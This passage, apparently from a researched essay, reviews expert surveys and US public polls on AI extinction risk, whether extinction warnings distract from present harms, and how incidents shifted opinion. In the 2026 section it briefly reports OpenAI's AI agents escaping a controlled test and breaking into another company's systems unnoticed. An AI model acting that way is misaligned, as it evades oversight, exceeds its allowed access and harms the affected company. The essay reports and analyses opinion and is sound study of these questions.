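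On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to put the median there.

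The respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. They agreed much more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritize more. They were again most concerned about false information, at 83%, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

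These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and AI systems had improved a great deal by then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most thought the main dangers came from how people use the technology. The sample is too small to show a trend.

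### Who answers

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that people who already worry about extinction are more willing to take part. AI Impacts tested this by looking only at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. These people are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, and their median in 2023 was also 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the median, but it does not show the views of the 85% of people contacted who did not respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the opposite worry, that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

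Estimates of AI risk differ between some groups of experts. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median estimate of 10% for human extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. The median was 5% in both industry and academia, but industry is a broad category. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals AI Impacts draws on.

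Researchers at companies and universities may think differently about some questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

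A different audience can give a very different estimate. Before a public event at Harvard University, people who chose to attend answered a question adapted from AI Impacts, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, partly to small changes in the question and partly to the two years of AI progress since the 2023 survey.

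Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an Australian trade news article, describes a June 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe in that study could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so these figures are not comparable with AI Impacts' 5%. When the experts named their top three concerns, no topic appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

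### Two outlooks among experts

These surveys measure how much experts disagree but give little information about why. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied, rating their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

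Field found that the answers tended to form two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, and also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that anyone can switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

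| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI better at science than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce such AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
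| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters describe beliefs that tend to go together, and an individual expert may not fit wholly into either. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The averages for safety researchers also call for caution. They seem to come from only seven people, since all nine match multiples of one-seventh after rounding. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship programme, to which Field also belonged.

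Field also measured how well the experts knew certain ideas from safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue similar intermediate goals, including their own survival, whatever their final goals are. Of the experts, 63% had at most heard of the idea, which is inconsistent with the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts.

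That conclusion assumes that learning the concepts makes people more concerned. Concern could equally lead people to learn the concepts, because someone who worries about runaway AI has a reason to read about it and perhaps make a career of it. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own data, in which the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Field's most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. Each side could therefore accuse the other of not knowing enough, which is how the information-deficit model explains the public's fears.

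### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Research might bring experts closer together if they disagree because they hold different beliefs about how AI works, but it probably won't if they want different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out which explains the disagreement. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme. The models then broke each argument into premises and compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, pair by pair.

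An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* sorted the premises into four types:

- Definitional premises state what a word means, such as what counts as control of an AI system.
- Factual premises state what is true.
- Causal premises state what leads to what, such as whether AI assistants could block attempts by other AI systems to manipulate people.
- Moral premises state what is good or right.

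In the September 2026 version, Koçak and colleagues separate forecasts from facts about the present and call moral premises "evaluative". They also distinguish root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

| Share of root disagreements | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
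| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Facts about the present made up 38.6% of the premises in the arguments about existential risk, more than any other kind, but caused only half that share of root disagreements. Optimists and pessimists mostly accepted the same description of today's AI and disagreed about where it would lead.

Koçak and colleagues illustrate expert disagreement with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about a forecast (whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up), a causal claim (whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable) and a fact (whether the historical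 pattern of countermeasures following new technology holds for dangers that allow no second chance).

Each type of disagreement needs a different remedy. People can settle factual disputes by collecting data. Forecasts improve as events unfold, and researchers can test causal claims. People who define terms differently need to translate between their vocabularies, and people with different values need to negotiate. By this count, evidence could in principle resolve about 85% of the root disagreements over existential risk.

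In practice the share is probably smaller. Successive measurements can show whether capabilities are growing gradually, and Yampolskiy and LeCun could both learn from them. Whether humanity could recover from losing control of a superintelligent machine is also a causal question, but nobody can safely test it. Researchers can study weaker systems, but the two men might disagree about how far the results apply to a superintelligent one.

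Evidence would do less to settle the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, reports that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the same kind of good as human company. Value judgments produced about a third of the disagreements in this debate, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

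The method is limited because podcast guests are not a representative sample of AI experts, and most of the pairs the models compared had never argued with each other. The models also had to infer the 42.5% of evaluative premises that speakers left unspoken. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the models' comparisons.

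Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists within each of the debates on extinction, jobs and companionship. Their figures do not measure disagreement over which of these dangers should come first, which was largely what the 2023 dispute was about.

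## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms

In 2023, critics of the extinction statement claimed that attention is finite, so focusing on a speculative catastrophe takes time away from present harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfakes. Researchers can test this causal claim, which bears mostly on convergence of priorities. If people's total concern is fixed, those worried about extinction and those worried about present harms can gain support only at each other's expense, but if worries about AI rise together, a warning about one danger may win support for work on the other.

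### Finite worry and finite attention

The crowding-out hypothesis predates the debate over AI. Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, advised campaigners to take care when raising concern about global warming, because people might then worry less about other dangers. The underlying idea, which psychologists call the finite pool of worry, is that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when one threat frightens them more, others frighten them less. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, distinguished this from a finite pool of attention, in which people think less about other threats but may be just as worried when they do think about them.

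The rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, is that worry about one threat increases worry about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both hypotheses and adds that people under pressure may also deliberately give slower hazards lower priority.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a test because it suddenly gave people in many countries a new worry. Sisco and colleagues used surveys, news coverage and Twitter to track attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to the virus and worried more about it, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, only partly because people believed the threats were connected. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK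 climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about the climate had weakened.

Concern about two dangers should be even more likely to rise together when both come from the same technology. According to Slovic's affect heuristic, people judge a technology's risks by their general feeling about it, so a frightening story about AI would make all its risks seem worse.

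### The headline experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction from AI draw attention away from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

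Each participant belonged to one of four groups. The first read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. The second read about present harms, the third about AI's benefits, and the control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

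Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. In Study 2, they rated the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3, they gave all three ratings.

| Rating | Study (scale) | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
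| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 preregistered hypotheses. With that many tests, some effects will look real by chance, so they also reported p-values adjusted upward to account for this.

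The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, as affect generalisation predicts, although only the Study 1 estimate is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The exception is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. Critics of the extinction statement feared this effect, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2. However, the studies differed in that Study 2 included Britons and had each person rate one statement of each kind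 instead of all of them. Weighted equally, the two results average to a drop of about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The experiments therefore rule out a large loss of concern about present harms, though a small loss remains possible.

Hoes and Gilardi also report that people worry more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading about extinction. Respondents did rate present harms higher on capability and likelihood, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. A blog post on the study, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, objects that respondents may just have thought extinction less likely. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which strengthens the objection, because someone who expects AI to escape control in 2045 would have to give extinction a low rating.

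A more important limit for the distraction argument is that every participant answered questions about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which immediately reminded anyone who had stopped thinking about them. The study could therefore detect a finite pool of worry but could hardly detect a finite pool of attention, and attention is what ran short in the pandemic. Participants also read only five headlines, once, and answered straight away. They came from Prolific, a website for research participants, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology but not otherwise matched to the population.

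The article draws no conclusion about whether talk of present harms weakens concern about extinction. It concentrates on the three ratings, though participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks and said whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development, and those in the second answered questions about AI policy.

### Newsrooms, foundations and legislatures

Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Institutions could still neglect present harms even if individuals keep worrying about them, because newspapers have limited space, legislatures have limited time, and neither is prompted to consider those harms as survey respondents are. According to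 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible in this way.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once argued that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Reacting to the study by Hoes and Gilardi, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and said that the feared effect on coalitions had not happened either. His first example of safety and ethics advocates benefiting from each other's work was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers.

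The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if they do handle them.

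Extinction competes with many other dangers for space in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts the harms that journalists describe into categories, including existential risk, damage to people's self-worth and damage to the environment. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets put more stress on mass harm and extinction, so some readers probably see such warnings more often than others. Both samples predate September 2026, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the chance of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

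An informal analysis posted on an online forum in late 2023 used Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations associated mostly with present harms. With general interest in AI held constant, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose with interest in existential risk. Interest in copyright fell, and interest in the phrase "AI ethics" fell slightly.

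The evidence is weak, as the writer admitted, because other events could have affected both kinds of search. The writer also works in AI governance and leans toward the catastrophic-risk side. The possible influence of other events also undermines the critics' claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then pull attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT brought in the interest and investment, and the faster development then made people worry about extinction.

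Funding is easier to measure than attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers' resources are limited and that more urgent harms should come first. But the best-known organisations working on present harms did not lose funding in the months after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but they can't show what the groups would have received without the talk of extinction. Foundations also often take months to change course, so any effect could have come later.

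The evidence on whether extinction warnings take up legislators' time is mostly anecdotal. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the British House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated apocalyptic fears distract them. Extinction has not dominated the agenda in Washington. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a commentator's account of one session, reports almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of existential risk. Newsday reported that members at a congressional hearing on AI safety raised existential fears alongside worries about sensitive government data, pornographic deepfakes and energy use. In September 2026, Common Dreams quoted a journalist's complaint that Congress had held almost no hearings on AI's threat to national security, privacy or employment.

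Present harms get little attention in federal documents on AI governance. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that 597 of 684 documents (87.3%) did not cover unfair discrimination, and only 5.4% covered it well. Many of these documents may have had no reason to mention it, and a single count cannot show whether another topic displaced it. If Congress has neglected both present harms and extinction risk, the more likely competitors for its attention are taxes, wars and elections.

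*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, whose author is mainly concerned about extinction, suggests that AI ethics has instead hurt efforts to prevent extinction. In his view, AI ethics became so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials came to distrust the word "safety" too, which made it harder to get them to listen to arguments about extinction. This is one commentator's impression, but a theory of finite attention would miss this kind of spillover between the two causes.

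### An evening at Harvard

A public lecture gives people longer to think than headlines, which take a minute or two to read. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

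*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports anonymous surveys that Kestin and Soares gave the audience before and after the event. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both. Attendees chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each band.

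The median overstates the change because the bands are wide and the middle person only had to cross one boundary. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer and 6 gave a lower one.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
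| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. The pattern among the rest makes sense, since people learn little from hearing an argument they already know. That does not explain the experts' drop, but only two of the ten self-rated experts changed their answers, which is too few to support any explanation. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values.

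The survey has other weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the main speaker co-wrote both the book and the paper that measured its effect. There was no control group, but random changes of mind would have gone in both directions about equally, so the evening probably persuaded some people. Half the audience is missing from the results, and those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been the least convinced. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when the discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known.

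The survey didn't ask about present harms, so it can't show whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from them. Before the event, newcomers and the experts in the room gave similar estimates, but by the end newcomers tended to give higher ones. The event also moved the audience as a whole further from the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

### Estimates, priorities and policy after one exposure

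A different programme can push estimates the other way. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, had two AI researchers argue that AI research poses an existential threat and two argue that it does not. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) records a swing of three points against it. Even that small shift is doubtful, because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. An hour or two of argument can change some people's estimates, but the direction depends on what they hear. Estimates would converge only if people who started far apart heard the same case and responded to it in the same way, and newcomers and experts at Harvard did not.

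Views on priorities changed less. At Harvard, agreement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, so the event mostly strengthened a view the audience already held. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters who had attended no such event agreed with the same sentence, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The sentence comes from the extinction statement and does not mention present harms, so someone can agree with it and still want regulators to deal with fraud first.

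Convergence on policy is harder to judge from these studies, but one message test gives a hint. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper also reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statements, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, and a message that motivates people may not persuade them to back any particular law. They take the risk of extinction seriously and recommend campaigning on present harms to build public demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks more broadly.

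## Whether incidents and public warnings bring opinions closer

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read a handful of headlines, and the Harvard audience listened for an hour. In 2026, Americans heard for months about AI systems breaking into real computers, and then heard the heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown. Polls throughout the year give some evidence on whether such events can bring opinions together.

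### What happened between July and September

In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had hacked into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the agents had escaped a controlled test and that neither company knew about the break-in at first.

The warnings followed in September, when a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a post in favour of slowing development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea and called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse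 of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on a poll for Politico, about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, as Hanna and Bender suspected in 2023.

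### One fear, six percentages

In late September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Both polls covered American adults, and it is very unlikely that opinion shifted by 40 percentage points between them.

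Other pollsters found different shares. Before the incidents, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll for the magazine The Argument, and YouGov asked a similar question about technology in general.

| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
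| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Moderate, significant or almost certain risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | After the first incidents, voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
| YouGov | March, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October, adults | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
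| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Much of the spread comes from how many mild answers each headline figure includes. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were "very" concerned with 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. Politico's 63% combines 37% who thought the risk significant or almost certain with 26% who called it moderate. The 38% and 37% are close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. So the autumn polls give roughly similar figures for the share of Americans who strongly fear extinction, a little over a third, and differ in how they count everyone else.

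The poll questions also differ in that one is about what AI could do and the other is about what is likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023, can be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking extinction is likely. A typical researcher could therefore be counted in Quinnipiac's 73% but not in The Argument's 27%. This also means the 73% figure doesn't show that the public gives extinction a higher probability than experts do.

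YouGov's question about "a technology" drew less concern than a question about AI alone, although logically it should have drawn at least as much, since it covers AI as well as nuclear weapons and every other technology. Part of the gap may be a real change in opinion between March and September, but people also respond more strongly to a named danger. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts made a similar mistake when they gave a lower probability to the broader of two outcomes.

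Ipsos also asked about other dangers, which may have lowered its extinction figure. In its poll for ABC, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that inequality would grow. Respondents who had just called job losses a high risk may have given extinction a lower rating because they thought it less likely.

Answers about AI's effect on society vary with whether a poll offers a middle option. In YouGov's March poll (2026), 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects, 16% expected positive ones, and about a quarter chose the option that the effects would be equally positive and negative. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% good. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact, 11% said it was having a positive one, and half were unsure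 or didn't answer.

Support for slowing AI also depends on which options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. When Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Politico's poll had no option to slow down, so some people who preferred that must have chosen each side. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll of 2,051 adults taken on 16–18 September, likewise found that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

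### What the repeated questions show

Comparing answers to different poll questions over time can produce misleading trends. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. After the incidents, Politico found 48% in favour of a pause. In May 2026, 71% told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the autumn, 64% said AI was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Treating each pair as a trend would suggest that Americans became less worried about AI after AI agents hacked a company.

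Only the same question, put to similar samples by the same pollster, can show a change.

| Statement and pollster | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same in August 2025 | 62% in 2026 |
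| I am concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, liberals) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| The same (YouGov, conservatives) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |

The most direct evidence comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question four months before the first disclosures and again two weeks after the executives' appeals. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the share expecting more harm than good from AI had risen 11 points in the year to March. That share then stayed level through the incidents and warnings. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for negative impact rose three points between August and September, to its highest since the question began in March, but with about 1,300 people in each sample, a difference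 of three or four points could be due to chance.

Most of the growth in pessimism about AI therefore came before July. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that some of the growth in pessimism came from people who previously had no opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to harm education rose from 54% to 64%, while the share with no answer fell from 15% to 9%.

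These questions, however, are about daily life, work and school, and a break-in by rogue agents might change people's minds about extinction but not about homework. The evidence on extinction seems to conflict: Reuters/Ipsos found about the same share as a year earlier, while YouGov reported rising concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken on 18–21 September, also reported rising concern.

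Both results can be right. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison covers about one year, while YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026, so some of the rise may have happened before August 2025. Reuters/Ipsos also asked whether something *could* happen. Someone who agreed in 2025 and became much more frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times, but would answer a question about the strength of their concern differently.

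YouGov found a 19-point rise among liberals and almost none among conservatives. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and nobody else's views changed, the national figure would rise by only about five points, which one pair of polls can easily miss.

Even a real rise in concern would be little evidence of people's priorities. In the poll for The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. In all, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't place AI among their top two issues. The AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call everything important, so these answers don't show which danger they would put first.

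### Party and age

In most of the polls, Democrats worry more than Republicans, but the gap varies a lot. About 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 told Public First that the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain. The gap is wider in the ABC poll, where 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. It is wider still in YouGov's mid-September poll, where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. CBS News found that views did not closely follow party or age, so the answer again depends partly on the question.

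Polls that repeated the same questions over time suggest that the political divide has widened. In 2023, conservatives were three points more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity, and by September 2026 they were 17 points less likely. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share expressing confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. These shifts cancelled out, so the overall figure hardly moved and stood at 46%.

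The Rutgers reversal was complete before the September warnings, so they cannot explain it. Trump's return to office is a more obvious candidate, since his supporters may have come to trust a technology he promotes and his opponents to distrust it. Democrats have also become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment, an objection unrelated to rogue agents. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about this effect, up from about half in 2025.

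Bristow and colleagues feared that AI would become a partisan subject and that this would stall regulation. So far the parties have diverged more in their attitudes than in the policies they want. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, although the party that had been more confident was now the less confident one. AP-NORC found majorities in both parties for keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties differ more over stronger measures. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported a pause.

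Younger Americans are now more pessimistic about AI than older Americans. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI development than those over 60. Pew Research Center reports that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, while it has kept rising among younger adults. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The shift among young people began before July, and no question asked of the same age groups before and after the incidents shows whether the incidents sped it up.

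The American pattern is not universal. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November. Asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated, 59% called them justified. The share rose steadily with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The American age figures concern society and the pace of development, not loss of control, so the different questions may explain part of the contrast.

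### Whether insiders and academics moved

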